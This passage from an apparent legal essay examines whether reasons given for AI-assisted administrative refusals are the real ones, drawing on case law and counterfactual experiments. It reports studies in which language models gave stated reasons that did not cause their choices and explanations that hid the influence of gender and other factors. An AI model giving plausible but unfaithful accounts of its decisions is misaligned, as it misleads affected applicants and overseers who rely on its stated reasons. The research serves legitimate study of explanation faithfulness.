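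The leading Canadian case is *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), in which the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed an official's decision to cancel the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The Court told judges to review the reasoning as well as the outcome, so they may set aside a refusal that could have been justified if the official didn't justify it. Judges must read the reasons in light of the record and without expecting perfection. But they may not supply their own reasons to "buttress the administrative decision", in the majority's words, quoted by Daly in *One Year of Vavilov*. The Federal Court has since applied *Vavilov* to refusals that officers prepared with processing software.

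### What timing is worth as evidence

Writing reasons at the time of the decision gives some protection against unfaithful ones. The official still remembers the case, doesn't yet know how the applicant will attack the decision, and has little to gain from inventing a ground when the real one is available. A lawyer who prepares a defence months later knows the applicant's objections and needs only a ground that withstands them, whether or not the official relied on it.

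Bayes' rule shows how much the timing is worth. Let F stand for a faithful rationale, U for an unfaithful one and C for a rationale that the decision-maker issued together with the decision. Then

P(F | C) / P(U | C) = [P(F) / P(U)] × [P(C | F) / P(C | U)].

The last factor is the weight of the timing as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that officials issue 90% of faithful rationales at the same time as the decision but only 30% of unfaithful ones, because inventing a good ground takes time. The factor is then 3, so the odds that a prompt rationale is faithful are three times the odds for rationales overall. A language model can write tailored reasons within seconds for whichever outcome an official enters, so unfaithful rationales can arrive as promptly as faithful ones. If they do, the factor falls to 1 and promptness is no longer evidence of faithfulness.

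The applicant's objections also become easier to anticipate. A model that has learned from past rulings can word its reasons to avoid the usual objections, and a department could instruct it to do so. Asking, as in *Nash*, whether there is a real risk that the reasons were composed later does not help if they were composed instantly to support the decision.

The timing rule is still useful because it holds a department to one account of its decision, which gives appellants something fixed to challenge. If the department could keep replacing its reasons, an appellant who disproved one would face another, and a model could write the replacement overnight.

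The department can still make a new decision with new reasons. When the *Chenery* dispute returned in 1947, the US Supreme Court recounted that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". The Court upheld the new order. Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, doubted that the DACA ruling would restrain a determined administration. An appellant who wins on this ground may therefore gain only a better-argued refusal. Language models make the better argument easy to produce, and the *Chenery* rule doesn't require anyone to check whether that argument is why the agency refused again.

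### Contrived reasons

Courts occasionally go further and find that a stated reason was a pretext, meaning it was not the real reason. The US Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the main American example. In March 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting.

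The Court first held that the decision was reasonable and reasonably explained on the evidence Ross had, so his reasons were legally adequate by the usual standard. But the parties had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record, and these didn't fit his explanation. Ross began working on the question about a week after he took office, with no sign that voting rights were involved. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director sought one from the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department, without success.

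The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General. Its formal request drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff, and the Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. The Court concluded that the voting-rights reason, the only one Ross had given, "seems to have been contrived", and it sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

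Nobody had to establish Ross's real reasons. The trial court called them unknown but unrelated to voting rights, and the Supreme Court didn't identify them either. Ross never gave a deposition, and most of the proof came from internal documents written before the decision. In an AI-assisted refusal, the nearest equivalent to "find the best rationale" would be an instruction to a language model to write grounds for a refusal that somebody had already entered.

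This test misses many unfaithful rationales. The US Supreme Court reaffirmed that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency had other, unstated ones. Suppose a benefits office uses a points system like the home insurer's and refuses claims that reach 10 points. A claimant from a flagged postcode applies late, and her refusal letter mentions only the lateness. If the postcode supplies all 10 points, a court could call the stated reason contrived. If lateness and the postcode add 5 each, the letter is still unfaithful, because she would have received the benefit without the postcode points. But the pretext doctrine would probably not help her, because lateness contributed to the refusal. She would need another argument, such as that the law forbids the office to consider postcodes.

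Four justices objected even to this narrow inquiry. Justice Thomas, writing for three of them, said the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He warned that political opponents could easily allege pretext and draw courts into endless disputes over evidence. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* quotes Justice Alito's blunter view that judges have no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

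Thomas's worry is stronger for mass decisions than for a census, because no court could read 12,000 pages about each refused visa. But a department may produce all its refusal letters with the same model and the same instructions. If so, a finding about those instructions in one case could be useful in thousands of others.

### Questioning an official and rerunning a program

American courts seldom let an appellant ask officials how they reached a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set rates for the market agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The trial court let the agencies question him at length about how he had studied an enormous record and consulted his subordinates, and about his disregard of a memorandum in their favour. The US Supreme Court held that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". It reasoned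 that his proceeding resembled a court's, that questioning a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that courts and administrative agencies had to respect each other's independence.

In 1936, in an earlier round of the same litigation, the Court had declared that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the Secretary had to consider the evidence himself. But the 1941 ruling left litigants with almost no way to find out whether he had done so.

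*Overton Park* allows an exception after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", and the US Supreme Court relied on it in the census case. The exception suits AI-assisted decisions badly because, as Sarid and Ben-Zvi point out, an algorithm never shows bad faith. The officer who signs an unfaithful letter may also sincerely believe it, in which case the exception would not apply.

The reasons for barring the questioning of officials apply much less strongly when an appellant wants to examine a program. Questioning can embarrass officials, take up their time and make them timid in the next case. A scoring system suffers none of these effects when an expert changes one date and runs it again, and it has no judicial responsibility to protect. Respect for an agency's independence is a stronger objection, since an order to rerun its software still intrudes on its work, and repeated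 orders could be expensive. But that is a reason to limit the number and scope of reruns, and only a weak reason to forbid them.

Some evidence closely related to the program would still raise the concerns behind *Morgan*. How much an officer relied on a score is a question about the officer's mind. An officer's prompts and discarded drafts may resemble a judge's exchanges with a clerk, and officials who expected them to be read out in court might stop keeping them. Rerunning the program also creates material that the decision-maker never saw, which a court might exclude as outside the record even if *Morgan* did not apply.

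Rerunning a decision also differs from asking for a new explanation. Changing a date and recalculating the score is an experiment on the system that decided the case. Asking a language model today why somebody failed last year produces a new text. A court that accepted that text as the reason for the refusal would be accepting a reason produced after the decision, which the US Supreme Court rejected in *Regents*.

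### European rights to an explanation

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes reasons part of a right to good administration. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, requires the statement to show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the person affected to understand it and for judges to review it. The Court treats this as a requirement of form, separate from whether the reasons are correct. Someone who believes that an institution hid its real purpose can allege misuse of powers, but must show through objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the institution acted solely or mainly for an end other than the stated one. This is about as hard to prove as pretext in the United States.

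*Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, concludes that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point when EU bodies rely on AI, but leaves several aspects unclear. It also concludes that neither data-protection law nor the draft Act filled these gaps.

A ruling of 27 February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), has since filled one of them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK insufficiently creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held that they must receive an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to obtain the result. A formula or a description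 of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough.

The "actually applied" standard comes closer to requiring faithfulness than any of the standards for reasons in American, English or Canadian law. Plausible grounds that the agency had not used would fail it, however well they justified the refusal. The explanation that the Court suggested can also be checked. If an agency tells a customer that a longer payment history would have raised the score enough, somebody can enter the longer history and see whether it does.

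The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023) the Court held that a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so adding a human signature doesn't necessarily exempt a decision. But the right probably doesn't cover a decision by an officer who reads an AI summary and then weighs the application. An agency can also claim trade secrets, and a regulator or court then has to balance the competing interests.

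Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions in which a person plays a larger part. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The relevant uses, listed in Annex III, include assessing eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and examining applications for visas and residence permits, but not home insurance. A supplier can argue that a tool, such as software that summarises files, is not high-risk because it performs only a preparatory task. IRCC similarly classes summaries as administrative work outside the decision.

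Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, including the rules on which systems count as high-risk. It does not change Article 86's date, so the right takes effect before the classification it depends on. Anyone who invokes the right in the meantime can expect a dispute over whether any system yet counts as high-risk. Article 86 also requires less than the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. A department could truthfully report that its system summarised the file, and list the grounds in the letter as the main elements of the decision, without revealing that an error in the summary decided the case.

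### Must good reasons be the real ones?

These rules reflect an unresolved disagreement about what reasons are for. Scholars comparing Danish law with German, French, British and EU law argue that administrative law requires a justification for a decision, not an account of its causes. Their example is a parent who is refused compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. The parent needs to know which condition in the statute the illness fails to meet, and why. An accurate description of the caseworker's neurons would not help, and they think the same of a description of an algorithm's mathematics. They would apply one standard to people and machines, under which the authority stays responsible and the parent can question its decision in ordinary language.

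This approach gives appellants reasons they can use. A parent who is told the statutory condition, the diagnosis and how the authority thinks they connect can appeal at once, without an expert or access to the model. If the grounds are sound and the statute leaves no discretion, any competent official would have had to refuse, and it is hard to see what the parent loses by not knowing what led this one to do so.

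But the comparison with neurons leaves out the considerations that an appellant cares about, such as a postcode or a nationality. A decision-maker can report these in ordinary language, without describing brain states or mathematics. They matter most where officials have discretion, because the law may allow a refusal on one ground and forbid the same refusal on another. The scholars themselves say that Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful and to correctly state the grounds that support the decision.

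The safeguard they propose, an "administrative Turing test", has the same problem. A caseworker and an AI system each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, finalises the decision from the more convincing one, and the system learns from the result. This should improve the drafting, but it also rewards plausibility, so the system could learn to write more convincing rationales that are no more faithful. The scholars can reply that the senior official makes the decision, so the rationale only has to match that official's grounds. That reply is good only if the official examines the case instead of just picking the better text.

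*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) argues that in many cases a responsible person must think the matter through. Pasquale discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI service draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review and sign each draft, and the department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Defenders of such systems compare them to a clerk who writes memos for a judge. Pasquale replies that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has some experience of, while a language model predicts words. He adds that the law in some places would not let the decision-maker rely on the clerk's summary either.

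*Tickner v Chapman* (1995) concerned a development on land that Aboriginal women considered sacred, for reasons they would not disclose publicly. A statute required the minister to consider the representations that people had made, and he relied on a summary. The Federal Court of Australia held that this was not enough. Justice Burchett accepted that assistants could help the minister find out what the representations contained, but said the minister had to evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel reasoned that a minister who read only a summary would be considering "someone else's view of them". An officer who decides from an AI summary without opening the file is in much the same position.

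Appellants can sometimes prove a breach of this duty from ordinary records. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), an Australian court inferred that the minister had not properly considered more than 700 pages of submissions, because he had at most 43 minutes for two people's cases. A log showing that a Nevada referee opened a draft and signed it 40 seconds later would support a similar inference.

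However, proving that an official thought about a case does not prove that the thinking produced the stated reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have thought about the stockings, but they still misreported why they chose them. Pasquale concedes that it may be very difficult to tell afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments or left a machine to refute them. He cites another law professor, Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" and worried that rubber-stamping is hard to define, hard to verify and costly to police. Pasquale also accepts that no minister can read every page, and would require personal attention only to arguments that could decide the case. Somebody has to identify those arguments first, and in a busy office an AI summary does that job.

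Sarid and Ben-Zvi base the duty to give reasons on what a public body owes to the person it refuses. They distinguish a motivating reason, which is the consideration a person acts on, from a normative reason, which actually favours the action. A lactose-intolerant person who declines a cake because they wrongly believe it contains milk has a motivating reason but not a normative one. They argue that the law requires motivating reasons, and cite the census case in support. The law doesn't require an account of brain activity, which can't count in favour of a decision, so the objection that people are black boxes too is misplaced. People can usually say what reasons they acted on, and others can criticise the answer.

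They also reject the idea that a department can satisfy the duty by publishing information about an algorithm's design. If an administrator refused someone a benefit and would explain only who appointed her, under which laws, and how carefully she avoids bias, the applicant still wouldn't know why she refused him, even if everything she said were true.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi's argument depends on the assumption that people generally know their own reasons. They admit that people sometimes give false ones, knowingly or not, but treat these as mistakes within a practice that mostly works. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that it works less well than they suppose, at least for quick judgments. They were also writing about prediction tools that give no reasons, whereas a language model will give as many as anyone asks for. Under their principle, a false explanation seems worse than a missing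 one, because it misleads the person whose judgment it is supposed to respect. But they don't treat the duty to explain as absolute, and they accept that faster and more accurate decisions may often justify leaving predictions unexplained.

All of these scholars could condemn a refusal like Kémy Adé's, which cited duties that appear nowhere in her application. Those duties can't justify the refusal, and an officer who had read the application would have noticed the error. The scholars would disagree about an accurate letter. Suppose a language model drafts a refusal that correctly says an applicant's duties don't match the occupation she claimed, and an officer signs it without opening her file. On the Danish-law view, she has received the reasons the law requires. Pasquale's view is that she should have a decision from somebody who has considered her application, even if the result is the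 same. For Sarid and Ben-Zvi, much depends on whether the mismatch actually led to the refusal, which she can't tell from the letter.

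## Testing a reason by changing the facts

An applicant can't tell from an accurate refusal letter whether the ground it gives led to the refusal, but she may be able to find out by changing her file. Many refusals name something that the file lacks, which implies a prediction. If an officer refused a visa because there was no bank statement, the same application with a bank statement should do better. Write *x* for the original file and *x* + *m* for the file with the missing document added. The reason then implies

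P(grant | x + m) > P(grant | x).

Changing a fact and rerunning the software is the most natural check for an appellant to use. She usually has the relevant document or can get it, she doesn't need a theory of how the system works, and anyone can understand the result. The check also addresses her own question of why the department refused her instead of accepting her. The rules of evidence determine whether she can make the department rerun its software.

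The strength of the prediction depends on how one reads the letter. "We refused you because the bank statement was missing" may mean that nothing else stood in the way, so the completed file should succeed every time. Or it may mean only that the missing statement counted against her, so adding it should raise her chances. Letters seldom make clear which is meant, and a department whose prediction fails under the first, stronger reading can switch to the second. An appellant would do well to get the department to commit to one reading before anyone reruns the file.

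### Supplying what a model said was missing

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this check on six small open language models. Each model read a factual question and several candidate answers, each with a short profile, and chose an answer. It then had to name a candidate it had ruled out and say what that candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi added the missing fact to the profile and asked the model the question again, with no record of its earlier answer.

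One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence, adapted from another film's profile, that put the death in 2010. The sentence wasn't true of this film, but it addressed the model's only stated objection, that the profile gave no date. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence, even though that film wasn't one of the two in the question.

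Any added sentence might have unsettled the model, so Rastogi ran each item under five conditions.

| What Rastogi added | Where | Result in this item |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nowhere | Same choice |
| The date of death | The rejected film | Switched to the rejected film |
| A sentence about a Chilean football season, of similar length | The rejected film | Same choice |
| The date of death | A film the model had not mentioned | Same choice |
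| The football sentence | The film the model had not mentioned | Same choice |

Comparing the two sentences in the same profile shows the effect of content, and comparing the same sentence in two profiles shows the effect of placement. The models always picked the most probable next word, so the unchanged rerun should have repeated the original choice, and it did in all 1,264 items.

The main result comes from three models that chose among four candidates, with about 380 usable items. In 25 of them, the model moved to the rejected candidate after Rastogi added the named fact but not after the irrelevant sentence. In 7, the reverse happened. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The interval is wide because only those 32 items count towards it. In the other nine-tenths of the items, the named fact and the irrelevant sentence had the same effect on whether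 the model chose the rejected candidate.

The stated reasons therefore mattered somewhat on average but made no visible difference in most individual items. This is partly due to the task, since a rejected film still has to beat the film the model chose, and fixing its one defect may not be enough. A visa applicant doesn't usually compete against another applicant, so a reason that made so little difference in her case would be harder to excuse.

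Rastogi made twelve comparisons of this kind. If none of the edits had a real effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant at the usual 5% level about 46% of the time. The Holm correction, a standard adjustment, makes the test for significance stricter to allow for this. Each cell below gives the odds ratio and the corrected p-value, which must be below 0.05 to count as significant.

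| Comparison | Three models, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact against irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | 3.57 (0.021) | 1.67 (1.000) | 2.13 (0.149) |
| Named fact against irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate | 2.83 (0.243) | 3.25 (0.245) | 4.40 (0.017) |
| Named fact, rejected against unmentioned candidate | 1.89 (0.243) | 0.83 (1.000) | 2.04 (0.035) |
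| Irrelevant sentence, rejected against unmentioned candidate | 2.11 (0.349) | 1.22 (1.000) | 4.00 (0.0008) |

Four comparisons passed. Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to test whether the named fact affected the unmentioned candidate in the four-candidate run, and that comparison failed. Its six-candidate version passed only because of one model, Mistral-7B. Results from the second group of models confirmed nothing, although the test had so few items that it could have missed a weak effect. The comparison of the named fact in two places no longer passed when Rastogi excluded rejections in which the model only ranked a candidate lower, without saying that anything was missing.

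The strongest result came from the irrelevant sentence. With six candidates, it was much more likely to change a model's choice when it appeared in the rejected candidate's profile than in the unmentioned one's. One explanation is that the rejected candidate was usually the runner-up. Before any edit, it had about twice the unmentioned candidate's probability, so a slight disturbance could be enough to put it ahead. Rastogi couldn't confirm this, because nearly all the items suitable for testing it came from one model. Similarly, if a system grants a borderline applicant's claim after she adds a document, the extra page may have changed the decision regardless of its content.

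About 32% of the model's specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. These complaints can be refuted without a rerun, but the test can't be run on them because there is no missing fact to add. Reading the profile doesn't show whether the model overlooked the fact or made up the complaint after choosing on other grounds. The same two explanations were possible for the robot panels in Kémy Adé's letter.

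Two technical problems would matter in a tribunal. First, the named facts read more naturally in their new surroundings than the irrelevant sentences did. Among the third of items where the two were closest in fluency, the headline odds ratio fell to 2.00, which could be due to chance. Second, in 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check, the program that read the models' answers initially recorded the model's choice as an option it had just rejected. Without the correction, six comparisons would have passed instead of four. An expert who reran thousands of refusals would need a similar program, and the other side would have good reason to inspect it. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the models' stated reasons caused their original decisions.

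### Changing facts that the reason leaves out

If an appellant suspects that a decision rested on a fact the letter never mentions, she has to change that fact and leave the stated reason alone. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-3.5 in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked it to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, an intelligent and compassionate man of 54 and a woman of 26 with excellent problem-solving skills. It preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Its explanations cited traits or skills 85% of the time and age 62%, but never gender.

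They then swapped the genders and kept everything else the same. If the explanations had been faithful, the model would still have preferred the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead, it preferred the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time. The stated reasons changed with the choice. One explanation from before the swap cited the younger applicant's problem-solving, and one from after it cited the older applicant's life and work experience, each plausible on its own.

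It was essential to run each version repeatedly. At these rates, with only one run of each, the same applicant would have won both times in about 40% of attempts (0.74 × 0.30 + 0.26 × 0.70), and in those cases gender would have seemed irrelevant.

Matton and colleagues turned this into a general measure. A second language model lists the facts in a question and rewrites the question with one fact changed or removed. The researchers then measure how much each change shifts the distribution of the tested model's answers, and how often its explanations present that fact as influential. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. On a test of social bias, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the models made misleading claims about which evidence had mattered. Running enough trials for every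 question would have been expensive, so the researchers pooled information across similar questions. An appellant could not do this with only her own file, but the department that refused her might, since it may have thousands of similar ones.

Another approach is to find words that change the answer and check whether the explanation mentions them. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) gave a small model a description of a man in a black suit and asked whether it followed that "a tall person in a suit" was present. The model answered that this was neither implied nor ruled out, because not all men are tall. When they changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model called it a contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit was black. But its explanation was that "a man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the added word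 "blue".

They looked for unmentioned words of this sort in three collections of questions. With the worst-performing model in each, they found one for 37%, 52% and 59% of the items. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the result depends on how well the search works. This warning applies even more to litigation, where an expert who tries enough edits on a refused file will probably find one that reverses the decision. A tribunal should therefore want to know how many edits the expert tried and whether anyone chose them in advance.

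Atanasova and colleagues also built new questions only from the model's stated reasons and checked whether the model gave the same answer. On common sense questions, its answer changed up to 40% of the time. The equivalent test for a refusal uses a file whose only problem is the missing document. If the office grants that file, the gap wasn't enough to cause a refusal on its own, though it may have contributed. This complements the test of adding the missing document, which shows whether the gap was necessary for the refusal.

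Mayne and colleagues object to edits that change one thing at a time. A single change may be too small to reveal how facts combine, and an artificial one can produce a case that makes no sense. When they applied the editing method from *Walk the Talk?* to breast-cancer data, it produced medically inconsistent patient records. The same problem arises in an immigration file if an expert changes the applicant's job title but not the salary or duties. The mismatch makes the applicant look suspicious, and the system may refuse the file for that reason. Mayne and colleagues instead used pairs of real records that differ in at most two features.

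Explanations helped observers overall, but the amount varied by subject. The predictive score, G, averaged 0.43 for diabetes and 0.06 for moral dilemmas about road accidents. For some combinations of model and subject, the explanations did not measurably help or made predictions worse.

Random variation in the models' answers accounted for only part of the shortfall. The researchers had two models answer the same cases repeatedly. An observer who always knew each model's most common answer would have scored 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. Observers given the models' actual explanations scored about 0.35 for both.

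Models' own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations borrowed from other models. For the Claude 4.5 family, G was 30.2% with the models' own explanations and 28.0% with borrowed ones. Most of the predictive value was therefore available to any capable model that saw the case and the answer. A rationale can predict reruns quite well even if it was only reconstructed from that information. The researchers also say that their score describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where a single failure matters, as it does to someone whose claim has been refused.

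### Fifty reruns of one refusal

An invented example shows how these controls would work in an appeal. A benefits office uses a language model to decide housing claims. It refuses one claim, stating that the file contains no tenancy agreement, and the claimant then finds the agreement. An expert runs three versions of her file through the same model 50 times each, with the same prompt and settings. One version is unchanged, one includes the agreement, and one includes an irrelevant document as long as the agreement, such as washing machine instructions.

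| Version of the file | Grants out of 50 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0% |
| With the tenancy agreement | 30 | 60% |
| With the irrelevant document | 8 | 16% |

The claimant's lawyer will want to compare 30 with 0, but the fairer comparison is with 8, because adding any document of that length helps a little. The effect of what the agreement says is

0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44,

with a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.61. Chance would hardly ever produce such a gap. The missing agreement therefore made a difference to how this system treats this file, as the letter implied. With the agreement, the system would more likely than not have granted her claim.

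The 8 grants also matter, because a gap of 8 to 0 would turn up less than once in a hundred such experiments if adding washing-machine instructions made no difference. The claimant could fairly argue that a system which grants claims because of irrelevant pages is unreliable, whatever its reasons. The system might also grant the unchanged file occasionally, despite the 0 grants here. If it did so 5% of the time, it would still refuse the file 50 times in a row about once in 13 attempts.

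The reruns don't show that the letter was complete. If the agreement had been the only obstacle, all 50 completed files should have succeeded, but 20 failed. Those failures may be random, or something else may have counted against her. Suppose the expert changes her nationality in the file, leaves the agreement out and gets 40 grants. The letter would then have omitted her nationality, although she would probably have been paid if it had been different. The rationale would be unfaithful even though the reason it gave had passed the earlier test. The reruns also don't show that she is entitled to the benefit, since the law may require something that the model ignores.

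Most claimants get at most one rerun. The two hypotheses to compare are that the agreement works at the rates in the table and that it works no better than the irrelevant document. A grant multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.60/0.16, or 3.75, while a refusal multiplies them by 0.40/0.84, or about 0.48. A claimant who sends in the missing document and is refused again has learned rather little about whether the first reason was the real one.

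### Results that settle nothing

If the agreement had produced 8 grants, the same as the instructions, the stated reason would appear to have had no effect. But a second ground may have been sufficient by itself, like the postcode points in the home insurer's system, so removing the first changed nothing. To find out, the expert has to change combinations of facts. Five possible grounds give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. A scoring system needs one run of each, and a language model tested 50 times on each needs 1,600 runs. That many runs is feasible for software but not for human officers. The test can still miss a ground that the expert didn't think to include.

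Operators can remove random variation by making the model always give the same answer to the same text, as Rastogi did. But in that experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence could still change the answer. With such a system, the expert can test how stable a decision is by rewording the file in ways that shouldn't matter and counting how often the decision changes.

The system may have changed by the time of the appeal. The expert can partly check for this by running the unchanged file again. If the current version approves the application 20 times out of 50, either the office has altered something or the original decision could easily have gone the other way. Fifty refusals wouldn't rule out a change, because a new version may refuse the same file for a different reason. The expert would then be testing the reason in the original letter against a system that didn't produce the decision.

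Reasons about weight or credibility are the hardest to test. An officer who writes that he isn't satisfied that a visitor will leave Canada hasn't said what evidence would satisfy him. If the visitor adds a property deed and then an employer's letter, he can find each insufficient without contradicting himself. If he doubts her honesty, he may doubt the new documents too. The test can still work by removing the fact that counted against her, but she can't change that fact about her own life.

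A department could make such reasons easier to check. In a letter to IRCC, the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association, or CILA (2025), suggested addressing doubts about credibility and fraud by having Canadian hosts notarise their invitation letters and having a relative or company post a bond to guarantee that the visitor leaves. These measures would also replace part of an officer's impression with requirements that a file either meets or doesn't. If an officer refuses an application because it has no bond, adding one should change the decision, and that can be tested.

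### Sending a refusal back to another officer

Canadian immigration law already produces something like a rerun. When the Federal Court sets a refusal aside, or the government settles before a hearing, a different officer normally decides the application again. *Kumar v. Canada*, decided on 12 March 2026, involved three refusals of the same application. The applicants' lawyer, Fateh, recounts in *When Justice Requires Persistence* that Subash Kumar and his wife, Rashmi, wanted to visit their two children, who were studying in Canada. The couple had jobs and business interests in India and had returned home from trips to Thailand, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. They applied in February 2024, and within days an officer refused them, finding that they were unlikely to leave Canada.

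The government settled the couple's court challenge, and the department refused them again on what Fateh calls essentially the same reasoning. The government settled a second challenge, then left the application undecided until the couple asked the court to order a decision. The department then refused them a third time. This time the couple declined to settle and asked the court to dictate the outcome and award them $15,000 in costs. *Applicant Case Summaries* (2026) describes the evidence for the third refusal as minimally detailed notes and a generic letter. Justice Angus Grant found the refusal unreasonable because the officer had not meaningfully considered the couple's ties to India or their travel history. He sent the application to another officer for an expedited decision and awarded the couple $1,000.

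The repeated refusals are weak evidence that the stated reason was a pretext. Nothing in either account suggests that the couple's circumstances changed in a way that answered the officers' concern, so the later decisions resemble Rastogi's unchanged condition more than the one with the missing fact supplied. Three officers who sincerely gave great weight to the children would have refused three times, and so would three who picked the same stock sentence after hardly looking at the file. Fateh says the department used Chinook for the first refusal and calls it artificial intelligence, which IRCC denies. Either way, a tool that offers officers ready-made reasons makes identical wording less informative.

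A more revealing rerun would have removed only the children from the file. If they were the obstacle, as the officers' reasoning implied, a couple with the same jobs and travel history but no family in Canada should have received visas. An officer can't forget that the children exist and decide again, but an expert could delete them from a program's input in a minute.

The lawyers' association, CILA, later announced that Justice Grant had referred to its letter in *Kumar*. According to the letter, it is "becoming increasingly common" for IRCC to refuse applications a second time on the same grounds after a court or a settlement has set the first refusal aside. CILA gives no figures, and its members represent applicants, so the letter is evidence that the pattern exists but not of how often it occurs. Law360's *IRCC officer failed to come to grips with Iranian girl's application* reports a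 similar case from 2024, also before Justice Grant. IRCC agreed to reconsider Vania Safaie's study permit application, refused it again, and had to reconsider it once more.

An applicant comes closer to the real test when she can add evidence. *Shandiz v. Canada*, a February 2026 Federal Court ruling, concerned an Iranian restaurant manager who wanted to study for an MBA in Toronto. After a settlement, the department reopened her application and gave her 30 days to update it, which she did. The new officer also refused her, noting that the letter from the applicant's employer promised a promotion but "does not articulate in detail the necessity of the international education". Her file contained a six-page study plan that explained how parts of the degree would help her in the new job.

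The complaint belongs with the third of Rastogi's that the models' own input refuted. The judge inferred that the officer had not reviewed the plan. If so, the reason may have been faithful, since an officer who never saw her explanation could sincerely have refused her for not giving one. The government's lawyer suggested that the officer might have found the plan too vague. The judge declined to speculate about reasoning that didn't appear in the decision and set the refusal aside without establishing why the officer had refused her.

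Human officers' decisions also vary, much as a language model's answers do when it picks its words at random. JURIST's *Canada dispatch* (2026) describes four graduates who submitted identical work-permit applications without language test results and got different outcomes. CILA reports groups of workers with similar evidence in which officers approved all but one or two. Comparing such cases tests a reason without rerunning the decision. If an officer says that missing test results required a refusal, a colleague's approval of an identical application casts doubt on that reason. But because officers vary, an applicant who succeeds on reconsideration can't be sure why. The result could be due to the change of officer, the new officer's knowledge that the first refusal didn't survive a challenge, or any documents the applicant added.

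A second refusal isn't unlawful in itself. In *Prabha*, decided in April 2026, the Federal Court upheld both the refusal of a visa to an Indian widow and a second refusal on reconsideration less than four weeks later. Some applicants never get the new decision they were promised. CILA complains that officers often don't answer requests for reconsideration, even when a lawyer has identified a clear error. In October 2025 the Federal Court ruled on the case of Martha Lucia Lozada Gomez. The department had agreed in a settlement to decide her application for permanent residence again, but then refused to do so. The judge called its conduct egregious and ordered it to pay her $10,000.

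## Questioning the system that gave the reason

An appellant who can't have her application decided again may still be able to ask about the first decision. At a merits appeal, her lawyer can often question the official who signed the refusal, and a tribunal could let the lawyer question the language model that drafted it. This helps only if the answers contain information about how the decision was made. Lawyers have long assumed this of human witnesses' answers, but psychologists have tested the assumption with mixed results, and the assumption is weaker still for a language model.

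### Human witnesses

Cross-examination often works by getting a witness to commit to a statement and then contradicting it. In a case like Kémy Adé's, the lawyer would first get the officer to confirm that they had read the whole application, and then ask for the page that mentions wiring control circuits. John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, a law review article, points out that Wigmore had no empirical support for this. Wigmore also thought cross-examination "almost equally powerful for the creation of false impressions".

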